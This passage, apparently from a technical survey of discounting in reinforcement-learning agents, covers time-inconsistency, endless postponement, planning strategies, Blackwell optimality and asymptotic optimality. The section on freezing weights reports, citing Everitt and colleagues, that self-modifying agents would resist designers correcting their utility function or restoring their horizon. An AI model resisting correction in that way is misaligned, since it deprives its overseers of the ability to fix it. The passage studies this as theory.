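| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0.81 and 0.729 | 1 and 0.9 | Yes |
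| Power (quadratic case) | 0.083 and 0.05 | 0.083 and 0.05 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, c = 1 | 0.333 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.5 | No |
| One distant step, m = 3 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | No |

A discount function needs proportional weights on all steps to pass, though two steps can be enough to show that it fails. Fixed-lifetime and power weights depend only on the date k, so a(t) is always 1. After step L, an agent with a fixed lifetime has no weights left, so it is indifferent between all policies. For geometric weights, a(t) is γ^(1−t). The agent that gives weight to only one distant step fails because it counts only step 4 at step 1 and only step 6 at step 3. The summable version of hyperbolic weights also fails because it depends only on delay and is not geometric.

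An agent keeps its plans if the weight it gives each time step stays fixed as it ages, whatever the pattern of weights. It could count only even-numbered steps, or value step 1,000 above all others, and still keep its plans. An agent with quadratic weights also keeps its plans, even though it becomes more patient with age, because at step 1 it already weighs distant steps against each other in the same ratios it will use when it reaches them.

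Even an agent that cares only about the present step fails the consistency test. At step 1 it considers every choice for step 2 equally good, but at step 2 it accepts only a choice with the highest immediate reward. This inconsistency is harmless, since the agent never abandons a plan that it cared about.

Three of Ring and Orseau's four agents are also time-inconsistent, because they use a moving window or a single distant step. Only the goal-seeking agent, whose weights are geometric, is time-consistent. Ring and Orseau do not discuss this, but it follows from their formulas and the theorem. The inconsistency probably matters little for their argument that a reward-seeking agent would tamper with its own inputs, because setting every reward to the maximum is best under any weights. It matters more when one of these agents has to choose when to act.

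### Endless postponement

In the waiting world, an agent with a window of two steps earns nothing. It counts the present step and the next one equally. At step 1, it can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at step 2, so it waits. At step 2, it can collect 2/3 now or 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. It always plans to collect at the next step and never does.

Unlike the lazy immortal agent of the previous section, which waited because it had no best plan, this agent has a best plan at every step and still receives the worst possible outcome. A longer window does not help, because an agent that counts ten steps plans at step 1 to collect at step 10, and at step 2 to collect at step 11. The agent that counts only the step three ahead keeps postponing collection in the same way. Strotz had noted that weights that rise with delay would produce a kind of miser, who saves for a planned expense and continually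 postpones it.

The agent with a two-step window would even pay to wait. Postponing is worth 1/6 to it at step 1, 1/12 at step 2 and 1/20 at step 3, and these gains add up to 1/2 if it postpones forever. Someone could sell it permission to wait at each step for slightly less than the gain, and so take almost 1/2 in total from an agent that never collects anything. This is a Dutch book, a set of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, list vulnerability to Dutch books among the problems of agents whose preferences change over time.

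An agent that discounts geometrically does what it planned. With γ = 0.9, it plans at step 1 to collect at step 3. At step 2, collecting immediately is worth 0.667 and waiting until step 3 is worth 0.675, so it waits. At step 3, collecting is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.72, so it collects.

Inconsistent agents can still keep their plans in some environments. In the waiting world, a hyperbolic agent with c = 0.1 plans at step 1 to collect at step 3. Its weights shift at each step, but step 3 remains the best date at steps 2 and 3, so it collects on schedule. Selden and Wei call a consumption plan "effectively consistent" when an agent with changing tastes has no reason to revise it, and they give sufficient conditions for such plans.

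Lattimore and Hutter raise the objection that many successful programs use a moving window. Programs for chess and similar games commonly search to a fixed depth, and serious inconsistency seems rare. Lattimore and Hutter presume that this is because few strategic games have rewards like those of the waiting world, which is plausible, but they do not test it. Such rewards can arise by accident. If a chess program gave a forced win the same score whether it came in two moves or in four, it could keep putting off the win. A small bonus for faster wins would solve the problem.

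### The cost of small inconsistencies

Most real agents that discount geometrically are slightly inconsistent, because computers round numbers and planners stop looking ahead at some depth. Lattimore and Hutter therefore ask how much an agent can lose if its weights are almost consistent. They measure the loss as regret, which is the value of the best plan at step 1 minus the value of what the agent will do if it replans at every step, with both values calculated using the weights that apply at step 1.

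For two times s and t, let D(s,t) be the total difference between the weights at those times, counting only steps that lie ahead at both:

D(s,t) = sum over k ≥ max(s,t) of |w(s,k) − w(t,k)|

With rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

regret ≤ ε + D(1,T) + D(1,2) + D(2,3) + … + D(T−1,T)

Here ε is any tolerance the user picks, and T is the first step from which the best plan has at most ε of value remaining. The 2011 paper omits the proof for lack of space, but the idea behind such a bound is simple. If two sets of weights differ by a total of D, switching from one to the other changes the difference in value between any two policies by at most D. An agent that replans with slightly different weights therefore chooses a policy that is at most slightly worse under the old weights.

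The weights need a common scale before this bound is useful. For a perfectly consistent geometric agent, D(t,t+1) is 1 at every step if the weights are written as γ^(k−t), but 0 if they are written as γ^k.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 uses the weights 0.9^(k−1) and ignores everything after step 500. If rounding makes each weight wrong by up to one billionth, with new errors at every step, then the weights the agent gives the same step at two successive times differ by at most two billionths. There are 499 such differences between steps 1 and 2, 498 between steps 2 and 3, and so on, for a total of 124,750. The regret is therefore at most about 0.00025, on a scale where the best conceivable plan is worth 10.

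Now suppose the weights are exact but the agent cuts off its plans, considering only the present step and the next m. Each new plan then includes one step that the previous plan ignored. With γ = 0.9, the bound is about 0.09 for m = 50 and 0.0005 for m = 100. For m = 9 it is 4.5, which is of little use because no ten-step plan can be worth more than 6.5. Lattimore and Hutter conclude that a cut-off does little harm if m is large enough.

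The actual regret can be much smaller than the bound. In the waiting world, the agent that looks only one step ahead and weighs the current and next steps equally never collects, yet its regret is 2/3 and the bound is 4. An agent that looks equally far ahead but discounts the next step with γ = 0.9 collects at step 3, as it would with an unlimited view.

Lattimore and Hutter also construct an example where the regret almost reaches the bound. At step t, their agent gives a small weight δ to every step after t and before a final date T, but no weight to step t itself. At any step it can start a stream of rewards, each just below 1, and the rewards are slightly higher the later it starts. Because the agent gives no weight to the present step, it always prefers to start the stream at the next one. It keeps putting this off until there is time for only one reward. By their count, the regret is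 more than (T−2)(1−ε)δ for a small ε, while the bound is (T+1)δ. With T = 100, these are about 98δ and 101δ. The agent loses almost everything even though the weights change by only δ from one step to the next, so the sum of the changes has to be small.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

The agents discussed so far are naive. A naive agent picks the plan that is best now and assumes it will follow that plan. A sophisticated agent knows how its weights will change and predicts what it will actually do. Pollak drew this distinction in 1968, building on Strotz's work.

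Lattimore and Hutter give the example of an agent that weights rewards on steps 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. When it reaches step 2, it will instead weight rewards on steps 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and end the game, which is worth 8. Or it can take a reward of 1 and continue to step 2, where it will choose between a final reward of 3 and a reward of 1 followed by 3 at step 3. Under the step 1 weights, continuing is worth 5 if the agent takes the final reward at step 2, and 9 if it waits until step 3.

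The naive agent continues because it expects a value of 9. But at step 2, taking the 3 is worth 9 by the new weights and waiting is worth only 6, so it takes the 3 and ends up with a value of 5 by its original weights. The sophisticated agent works backwards from step 2, sees that continuing would bring only 5, and takes the 4 for a value of 8.

Strotz called this second approach consistent planning, or choosing the best plan among those one will carry out. He thought such a consumer would act like a geometric discounter whose rate matched the rate at which the consumer's true weights were falling at the present moment. Pollak contradicted this when he found that, with logarithmic utility, the sophisticated consumer consumes exactly as the naive one does. With hyperbolic weights, c = 1 and ten units of time, the naive consumer's initial rate of consumption would use up the stock in about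 2.4 units. The initial rate under Strotz's rule would use it up in about one.

In the three-step example from earlier, the naive and sophisticated consumers both take 18, 10 and 5. The sophisticated consumer knows that at step 2 it will take two thirds of what is left, not the three fifths planned at step 1. But with logarithmic utility, changing these shares adds the same constant to the value of every first choice, so the best first choice stays the same. Under other utility functions the two consumers generally choose differently, though sometimes only slightly. For example, if utility is the square root of consumption and the stock is 49, the naive consumer takes 36 at the first step and the sophisticated one takes about 36.15.

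An endless future has no last step to work backwards from. In 1973, Peleg and Yaari treated the person at each date as a separate player in a game and looked for Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by acting differently while the others' strategies stay fixed. Lattimore and Hutter use a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which requires that after every possible history the agent at that step cannot gain by changing its action, given what the policy prescribes for all other steps.

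One can prove that a subgame-perfect policy exists by cutting the game off at later and later dates. Backwards induction finds a subgame-perfect policy for each shortened game. Because the set of policies is compact, a subsequence of these policies converges to a limit. Because value is continuous, that limit is subgame-perfect in the full game.

This proof works for summable weights, but it has the same gap as the 2011 existence theorem because it relies on the same continuity argument. No subgame-perfect policy exists in the undiscounted waiting world, even though that world satisfies the 2011 assumptions. If a policy prescribes collecting at infinitely many steps, the agent at any of them would rather wait for the next one. If it prescribes collecting at finitely many steps, or at none, the agent at some later step would get nothing by waiting and would rather collect.

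Continuous choices cause a different problem, as Peleg and Yaari showed with an example. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, give a similar one with four steps. The agent gives the present step a weight of 1 and each later step a weight of 1/2, and utility equals consumption:

1. At step 1, the agent picks a number x between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − x.
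2. At step 2, it consumes either 0.4, followed by 1 at each of the last two steps, or 1, followed by a further choice.
3. In that further choice, it consumes either x at step 3 and nothing at step 4, or nothing at step 3 and 1 at step 4.

At step 3, the agent will take x if x is above 0.5. It foresees this at step 2 and chooses the 0.4, which is what the agent at step 1 wants. The outcome is worth 2.2 − x at step 1, so a smaller x is better as long as it stays above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the agent at step 3 is indifferent. The agent at step 2 can then count on 1 at step 4, so it consumes 1 immediately, and the value at step 1 falls from almost 1.7 to 1.5. No x is best, because the agent can always choose one slightly closer to 0.5. Gul and Pesendorfer show that under fairly general conditions, consistent planning with continuous choices breaks down whenever there are more than three periods.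 Lattimore and Hutter avoid this by assuming finitely many actions.

Subgame-perfect policies, when they exist, may not be unique. In the waiting world with a two-step window, one policy collects at every odd step and the other at every even step. Both prescribe actions for steps that the agent reaches only if it has not collected before. Under the even policy, the agent at step 1 waits because it knows it will collect at step 2. The agent at step 2 collects because, if it waited, the next collection would come at step 4, outside its window. The agent collects 1/2 at step 1 under the odd policy and 2/3 at step 2 under the even policy. With a ten-step window, there are ten such policies, with rewards between 1/2 and 10/11.

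Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the agent at step 1 could choose the even policy because it moves first. But the agent at step 2 could use the same argument to switch to the odd policy, which then gives it a reward of 3/4 at step 3. If the agent chooses again at every step, it never collects a reward. Sophistication therefore prevents endless postponement only if something makes the agent stick to the policy it has selected. Lattimore and Hutter find the question of how the players would select a policy surprisingly understudied, and consider it another reason to use time-consistent weights. With consistent weights, naive and sophisticated agents obtain the same value, and no plan does better.

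### Freezing the weights

Strotz's other strategy is precommitment, in which a person removes future options or attaches a penalty to them. His examples include savings plans with poor returns and his own decision to have his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, forgoing interest he could have earned. In the three-step example above, commitment would raise the sophisticated agent's value from 8 to 9, so the agent would give up to 1 unit of value to commit. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it already expects 9. Gul and Pesendorfer use this difference to infer what an agent expects of itself. An agent that strictly prefers a smaller set of options must expect that it would choose one of the excluded options if it had the larger set.

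An agent that can edit its own code has a more direct way to commit itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model agents that can replace their policy or utility function at any step. A "realistic" agent predicts how an edit will change its behaviour and judges the results by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function, at least for the histories it reaches. An "ignorant" agent doesn't account for how edits change its future actions, so it is indifferent to them and may damage itself by accident. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it gives itself one that is always satisfied.

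Everitt and colleagues assume geometric discounting throughout, so their agents never disagree with their later selves about how much each step counts. If the weights are inconsistent, the same reasoning implies that a realistic agent has a motive to keep its current ones. At step 1, it judges every possible future by w(1,k). If it leaves its code alone, its later selves will use other weights, and its loss as measured by w(1,k) will be exactly the regret defined above. Editing its code to keep using w(1,k) avoids this loss. A reliable edit that doesn't otherwise reduce utility is therefore worth making whenever the regret is above zero. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the edited agent is time-consistent, so it has no reason to change its weights again.

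An agent that freezes only its weights can still learn and respond to new opportunities, because a policy specifies an action for every history. Strotz thought that people rarely commit themselves because they are unsure what opportunities they will have and what they will want. Uncertainty about opportunities would not deter this agent from freezing its weights, and neither would uncertainty about its future utility function if, like the realistic agent, it judges the future by its current one.

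The edit attaches the weights to dates, which can greatly change the agent's behaviour. An agent with a ten-step window that freezes its weights at step 1 becomes an agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps, so in the waiting world it collects at step 10 instead of never. A hyperbolic agent with c = 1 that freezes its weights at step 1 gives step k a weight of 1/k from then on. Before the edit, the next step always counted half as much as the present one. After it, the next step counts half as much at step 1 but 99% as much at step 100, so the agent grows more patient over time even though its designers built it to be permanently impatient.

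This may not fully apply to real systems, because Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate the agent's abilities. They assume it can make any modification at any time and knows what each one will do, and they name relaxing the second assumption as an important next step. A naive agent would see no benefit in freezing its weights. If the edit took effort, an inconsistent agent might also put it off, like any other unpleasant task.

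Everitt and colleagues point out that realistic agents would resist designers who tried to correct a badly specified utility function, and that an agent meant to learn its values might change itself so that it no longer learns. An agent with frozen weights would likewise resist designers who tried to restore its original horizon function, because restoring it would lower the agent's value as measured by those weights. An agent that had frozen a ten-step window at step 1 would resist only until step 10, after which it would have no weights left and would be indifferent to the change.

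## Growing horizons, average reward and unlimited patience

Geometric weights give an agent finite values, a best plan and consistent choices, but they permanently limit how far it looks ahead. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.1 at every step and can at any time start a project that gives no reward for n steps and then 1 at every step forever. Delaying the start by one step gains 0.1 now and loses 1 after n steps. The agent therefore starts at once if γ^n is above 0.1 and never starts if it is below. With γ = 0.95, it accepts projects that take up to 44 steps to produce a reward and refuses longer ones, however old the agent is. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 229 steps.

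Raising γ moves this limit without removing it. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter points out that every way of damping future rewards introduces a time scale, and that letting γ approach 1 brings back the problems of an undiscounted future. The agent also cannot raise γ as it ages without becoming time-inconsistent.

### Horizons that grow with age

In 2002, Hutter proposed attaching the weights to dates and letting them fall more slowly than geometric weights, while keeping their total finite. The effective horizon then grows as the agent ages. With quadratic weights, the agent in the example above eventually starts projects of any length. It starts a project of 100 steps at step 46 and one of 1,000 steps at step 462. It plans these dates at step 1 and keeps to them, because date-based weights are time-consistent.

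The table gives effective horizons in steps for the main cases in Hutter's 2006 paper.

| Weight on step k | At step 10 | At step 100 | At step 1,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 1,000 steps | 496 | 451 | 1 | Shrinks with age |
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | 14 | 14 | 14 | Constant |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Equal to age |
| k^(−1.5) | about 30 | about 300 | about 3,000 | Three times age |
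| 1/(k ln² k) | about 100 | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 | Age squared |

For weights of the form k^(−1−ε), the total weight from step k onward is roughly proportional to k^(−ε). This total halves when k grows by a factor of 2^(1/ε), so the effective horizon is about 2^(1/ε) − 1 times the agent's age. This multiple is 3 for ε = 0.5 and 1,023 for ε = 0.1.

Hutter recommends quadratic weights in the 2006 paper, in part because nobody has to choose a time scale for them. This is only partly true, since the horizon depends on where the count of steps begins. The weights 1/((k+999)(k+1000)) are quadratic weights for an agent whose count starts at 1,000, and they give it an effective horizon of 1,000 at its first step. The starting point matters a great deal at first and less as the agent ages.

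In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter is uncomfortable with limiting the horizon to a multiple of age and prefers the weights 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the number k. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function. With these weights, a later step can count for more than an earlier one. For example, a short program can output 1,000,000, so step 1,000,000 counts for more than most steps with six-digit numbers.

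### Why a moving cut-off is not enough

A simpler scheme would weight all steps equally up to a cut-off that moves further away as the agent ages. Hutter warns in a footnote to the 2002 paper that an agent at step k that plans up to step k² can perform very poorly. The footnote gives no example, but *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes a world that shows how this can happen.

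In that world, an agent that works without reward for s steps in a row can then take s² steps of holiday, each with a reward of 1. If the agent knows it will live for 110 steps, its best plan is to work for 10 steps and take the other 100 off. Suppose instead that it uses the cut-off k² and has worked for its first ten steps. At step 11, it plans up to step 121. If it stops working now, its holiday lasts until step 110, and it can then work for 3 of the last 11 steps and take 8 off, for a total reward of 108. If it works for one more step, it can take all 110 remaining steps off, so it keeps working. At step 12, the cut-off has moved to step 144, and working for one more step yields 132 instead of 130. The comparison favours work at every later step too, so the agent works forever and never receives any reward.

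Weights of 1/(k ln² k) also give the agent an effective horizon of about k² steps. But these weights have a finite sum, so the agent has a best plan, and they are attached to fixed dates, so it carries that plan out. Working forever has no value, so it cannot be the best plan.

A window proportional to age has the same defect as the moving cut-off. In the waiting world it doesn't produce the same behaviour as power weights, although Hutter suggests that the two are qualitatively the same. The quadratic agent collects at step 1. An agent whose window is twice its age plans at step 1 to collect at step 2, at step 2 to collect at step 5, and at step 3 to collect at step 8, so it never collects.

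### Average and discounted value late in life

An agent could also avoid choosing weights by maximising its long-run average reward per step. Hutter's 2006 paper compares this average with discounted value for any sequence of rewards r(1), r(2), … between 0 and 1. The average up to step m is

U(m) = (r(1) + … + r(m)) / m

Writing w(k) for the weight on step k and W(k) for the total weight from step k onwards, the discounted value of the future from step k is

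V(k) = (w(k) · r(k) + w(k+1) · r(k+1) + …) / W(k)

Hutter proves that if the weights are summable and never increase, and if U(m) and V(k) both converge as m and k grow, then their limits are equal.

One limit can exist without the other, depending on how fast the horizon grows. Hutter measures the horizon here by W(k)/w(k). If this ratio grows at least in proportion to age, convergence of the average implies convergence of the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to age, convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average. Power weights meet both conditions, so with them either both limits exist or neither does. Hutter also shows that neither condition can be weakened.

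The proof of the first implication splits the weights into layers. Because the weights never rise, each layer gives equal weight to every step from k up to some later date, so V(k) is a mixture of ordinary averages. If all the averages U(m) from some point on are within ε of their limit, V(k) is within (1 + 2k · w(k)/W(k)) · ε of that limit. For quadratic weights, this factor is always below 3. For geometric weights with γ = 0.9, it is 21 at step 100 and 201 at step 1,000, so the discounted value can keep fluctuating widely even as fluctuations in the average shrink.

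Three of Hutter's reward sequences illustrate the possibilities. The first alternates between 1 and 0. The second has runs that grow by one each time (1, 00, 111, 0000 and so on). In the third, each run is twice as long as the one before.

| Rewards | Long-run average | Geometric, γ = 0.9 | Quadratic | 1/(k ln² k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101010… | 1/2 | Alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
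| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between almost 0 and almost 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the second sequence, the runs eventually become much longer than the geometric agent's horizon. The geometric agent's discounted value is above 0.995 at the start of the run of 51 ones and below 0.006 at the start of the run of 50 zeros. The quadratic agent's horizon grows faster than the runs, so it averages over more and more of them. In the third sequence, the runs grow in proportion to age. Only the horizon that grows like age squared covers more and more of these runs, so only the values in the last column have a limit.

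If the weights can rise, the two limits may differ. An agent that gives no weight to odd-numbered steps assigns a value of 0 to the reward sequence 101010…, although its average reward is 1/2. The weights 2^(−K(k)), which Hutter prefers, also rise and fall, so the theorem does not cover them.

### Average reward

The theorem compares two ways of valuing the same rewards late in life, but agents that maximise one or the other can still behave very differently. In the holiday world, an agent maximising average reward can work for 1 step and rest for 1, work for 2 and rest for 4, work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. Its average reward is 0.875 after ten rounds and 0.985 after a hundred, and it approaches 1, the highest possible value. This policy is therefore optimal for average reward, although the best plans for longer and longer lifetimes converge to endless work.

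The drawback of average reward is that no finite delay lowers it. If the button starts an endless reward of 1 per step, the long-run average is 1 whether the agent presses it now or after a million steps. In the waiting world, every policy has an average of 0, because a single reward adds nothing to the long-run average. Hutter points out more generally that, in simple environments, an agent could do anything for a finite time, then switch to an optimal policy and still have the same average.

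For this reason, Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the average-reward criterion "often too asymptotic". The usual refinement breaks ties by bias, the total by which a policy's rewards exceed its own long-run average. Suppose one policy earns 3 at the first step, another earns 0, and both earn 2 at every later step. Both average 2, but their biases are 1 and −2. If policies also tie on bias, further corrections can separate them. In general environments, this total may be infinite or oscillate without settling, so the refinement is not always available.

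### Overtaking

Economists often associate the overtaking criterion with Frank Ramsey and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. The criterion ranks one stream of rewards above another if the first stream's running total is higher from some date onwards. An agent that presses the button now stays one payment ahead forever of an agent that presses it at the next step, so the criterion ranks pressing now higher. It also ranks a payment at every step above a payment at every hundredth step, although both totals are infinite.

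Some streams are incomparable under this criterion. Take these two:

- 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, …
- 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, …

The first stream is ahead by 1 after one step, level after two, behind by 1 after three and level after four, and the cycle repeats. Neither stays ahead, so the criterion gives no ranking. The variant in *Treating the Future Equally* allows comparisons along a chosen sequence of dates instead of at every date. The ranking would then depend on the dates chosen, because the first stream is ahead at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second is ahead at steps 3, 7, 11 and so on.

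A best policy may not exist even when the overtaking criterion ranks every pair of policies. In the waiting world, collecting one step later always overtakes collecting now, and collecting at any step overtakes never collecting.

### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell proposed in 1962 that a policy should be optimal for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. In the project example with n = 100, starting at once is optimal for every γ above 0.977, so it is Blackwell optimal. For n = 1,000, the threshold is 0.998. Each project has its own threshold, but no single γ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

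Unlike average reward, this criterion penalises finite delays. It also ranks the two streams that overtaking could not compare, because the first stream's discounted total is higher by (1−γ)/(1+γ²). This difference is positive for every γ below 1, although it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

A Blackwell optimal policy exists in every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The agent need only consider policies that always take the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. The value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ, so any two values either coincide or cross finitely many times. After the last crossing, the ranking stays the same as γ approaches 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) adds that the discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore divide into finitely many intervals, each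 with its own optimal policy.

The argument fails in the waiting world, which has infinitely many states because the reward depends on the date. The best time to collect is step 31 at γ = 0.999, while steps 99 and 100 tie at γ = 0.9999. The best date keeps getting later as γ rises, so no policy is optimal for all γ near 1, and the optimal policies converge to never collecting.

Even in finite environments, the required patience can be extreme. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites examples with n states and random transitions in which 1/(1−γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a billion steps for 90 states. Standard algorithms take longer as 1/(1−γ) grows, so simply choosing a very high γ can be impractical. No known algorithm computes Blackwell optimal policies in polynomial time.

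Allamigeon and colleagues improve the known bounds on this threshold for environments with whole-number rewards and rational probabilities. Policies can be compared first by average reward, with ties broken by bias and then by further corrections, and they also show how many of these tie-breaking levels are enough. For rewards of a fixed maximum size, this number grows no faster than the square root of the number of states.

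Learning a Blackwell optimal policy is also difficult because a tiny change in rewards can change which policy is Blackwell optimal. In a simplified version of Boone and Tuynman's example, one policy earns 3 and then 2 forever, and the other earns 0 and then 2 + θ forever. If θ is 0.01, the second policy is better for γ above about 0.9967. If θ is 0.001, it is better only for γ above about 0.9997. If θ is zero, the first policy is better for every γ. A learner that sees noisy rewards can never rule out a very small positive θ, so it can never be sure the first policy is Blackwell optimal.

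Boone and Tuynman nevertheless construct an algorithm whose probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero, provided every state can be reached from every other. It treats nearly equal policies as tied and then compares them by the next criterion. The tolerance for a tie after t steps is t^(−1/4), or 0.1 after 10,000 steps, which shrinks slowly enough to allow for noise in the estimates. The algorithm can stop with any chosen level of confidence below 100% if and only if a single policy satisfies the standard optimality equations for average and bias. This condition is the same whether the goal is the best average, the best bias or Blackwell optimality, though certifying Blackwell optimality, the strictest of the three, may take longer.

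*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Blackwell optimality to the length of a language model's answers. Suppose one policy answers correctly 90% of the time after 100 tokens, and another 80% of the time after 10 tokens. If each token discounts the reward for a correct answer by γ, the first policy has the higher expected discounted reward only when γ is above about 0.9987. Blackwell optimality therefore ranks policies by accuracy first, and by length only when their accuracy is equal. The paper proves that Blackwell-optimal policies exist for restricted finite classes of policies.

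### Whether later steps may count for less

All three undiscounted criteria are meant to avoid favouring early rewards merely because they are early. Ramsey gave the classic objection to such favouritism in 1928. *Equitable preference relations on infinite utility streams* (2020) recounts that he called discounting one generation's utility relative to another's "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Because he was objecting to how different generations are treated, his objection applies most directly to an agent whose utility measures other people's welfare. It applies less directly to an agent that discounts only its own enjoyment, since no one else is made worse off.

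Economists express Ramsey's demand as anonymity, which requires that swapping the utilities of two steps never changes how good a stream is. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) points out that a function assigning the same value to every stream is trivially anonymous. A useful ranking should therefore also satisfy the Pareto principle, under which a stream is better if it has more utility at some step and no less at any other.

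Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that these two conditions conflict with continuity. The conflict is easy to see if continuity means that streams count as close when they agree for a long time, as policies did in the existence proof:

1. Consider a stream with utility 1 at step 1 and 0 afterwards. By anonymity, moving the 1 to step 2, step 100 or any other step leaves the stream equally good.
2. As the 1 moves later, the streams agree with the all-zero stream for longer and longer. By continuity, the all-zero stream must be as good as they are.
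3. By the Pareto principle, the all-zero stream must be worse, which is a contradiction.

Each undiscounted criterion fails at least one of these conditions. Average reward is anonymous but violates the Pareto principle, because one extra reward leaves the average unchanged. Overtaking satisfies both but cannot rank every pair of streams. Positive summable weights satisfy continuity and the Pareto principle but violate anonymity. These trade-offs are a strong reason to accept some discounting in an agent that needs a best plan in every environment, although they do not show that Ramsey was wrong about ethics.

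Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few assumptions about a single consumer imply impatience for broad classes of consumption programmes. These assumptions include continuity, sensitivity to changes in consumption, and stationarity. Under stationarity, the ranking of two programmes stays the same if both are postponed by one step and the same first step is put before each.

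For an agent that adds up weighted utilities, stationarity requires the weight to change by the same factor at every step, so the weights must be geometric or equal. Continuity in Koopmans's sense requires that a small enough change at every step has only a small effect on value. Adding 0.001 to the utility of every step changes the value by 0.001 times the total weight. The total weight must therefore be finite, which rules out equal weights and leaves γ below 1.

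Quadratic weights satisfy this continuity requirement because their total is 1, but they violate stationarity. At step 1, the quadratic agent prefers a reward of 0.4 at step 1 to a reward of 1 at step 2, since their weighted values are 0.2 and 0.167. If both rewards come one step later, their weighted values are 0.067 and 0.083, and the agent prefers the larger reward. It never reverses a choice between two fixed dates as they approach, but whether it will wait one step for a larger reward depends on its age.

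## What a longer horizon costs an agent that must learn

The case for growing horizons has so far mostly concerned agents that know the consequences of their actions. An agent in an unknown environment has to learn those consequences, and the further ahead it looks, the longer the plans it has to test. In some classes of environment, a growing horizon gives the agent enough time for these tests. In the widest class, the tests take up so much of its time that it can fail to learn even by a lenient standard.

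### Two standards of success

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, measure learning at each step by subtracting the value of the agent's own policy from the value of the best policy for the true environment, given the history so far. They divide both values by the total remaining discount weight, so the difference always lies between 0 and 1.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this gap tends to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over all steps so far tends to zero in every environment in the class. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough. For example, if the gap is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 at all other steps, the average over the first million steps is 0.00002.

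Both standards compare policies only from the agent's present history onwards. An agent that enters an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there. In the waiting world, any agent that has collected meets both standards, even if it collected far too early. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable when mistakes can be permanent.

Their class contains every computable deterministic environment. They assume that the discount weights depend on the date and have a finite sum, and that some future date always has positive weight, which excludes fixed lifetimes.

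### Why the strong standard is out of reach

For computable weights of this kind, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the whole class. The proof uses two environments that the agent cannot tell apart. With γ = 0.9, it runs as follows:

1. In the first environment, the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing, so the best policy always plays up.
2. Three downs in a row use up 27% of the remaining weight and lower the agent's value from 0.5 to at most 0.365. A strongly optimal agent can afford this only finitely often, so after some step T it never plays down three times in a row.
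3. The second environment is the same until step T. After that, three downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for the third down and for every later one. The agent never plays such a run, so it sees the same rewards as in the first environment.
4. In the second environment, always playing down is worth at least 0.81 at any step after T. The agent gets at most 0.5, so the gap never falls below 0.31.

For other weights, the run must be long enough to cover a quarter of the remaining weight. To meet the strong standard, the agent must in effect stop exploring, so it cannot discover anything that only exploration would reveal.

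AIXI fails to meet even the weak standard in this class. Hutter had conjectured that it would meet it, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Lattimore and Hutter believe that adding regular exploration would fix this, though they do not prove it.

### Short bursts under geometric weights

With geometric weights, some agents do meet the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all the environments in the class and acts on the first one that fits its history. At each step n, it also starts a burst of exploration with probability 1/n. The burst lasts log n steps, and the agent chooses each action by tossing a coin. By step one million, it has on average started about 14 bursts and spent roughly 100 steps exploring.

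The proof that this works, with probability 1, assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. The agent discards an environment when the history contradicts it, and it never discards the true one. It therefore settles on one environment as its permanent model.
2. Suppose that the model's best policy leaves a sizeable gap on a lasting share of steps. The probabilities 1/n at those steps add up to infinity, so infinitely many bursts start there.
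3. The model correctly predicts the results of its own best policy, which the agent follows most of the time. It must therefore be wrong about the truly best policy, or it would have recommended that one. Following the truly best policy for some number of steps h would expose the error. Under geometric weights, h depends on γ and the size of the gap but not on the agent's age, so the bursts eventually become longer than h.
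4. In each burst, the coin tosses have the same small chance of matching the best policy for that long. Sooner or later they match, and the history contradicts the model, which is impossible by step 1.

Exploration's share of the agent's time shrinks towards zero, so the agent's own value is then also close to the best on average. But the guarantee can take an extremely long time to apply. With γ = 0.9, the next 44 steps hold 99% of the weight, and exploration bursts only become that long after about 10^19 steps.

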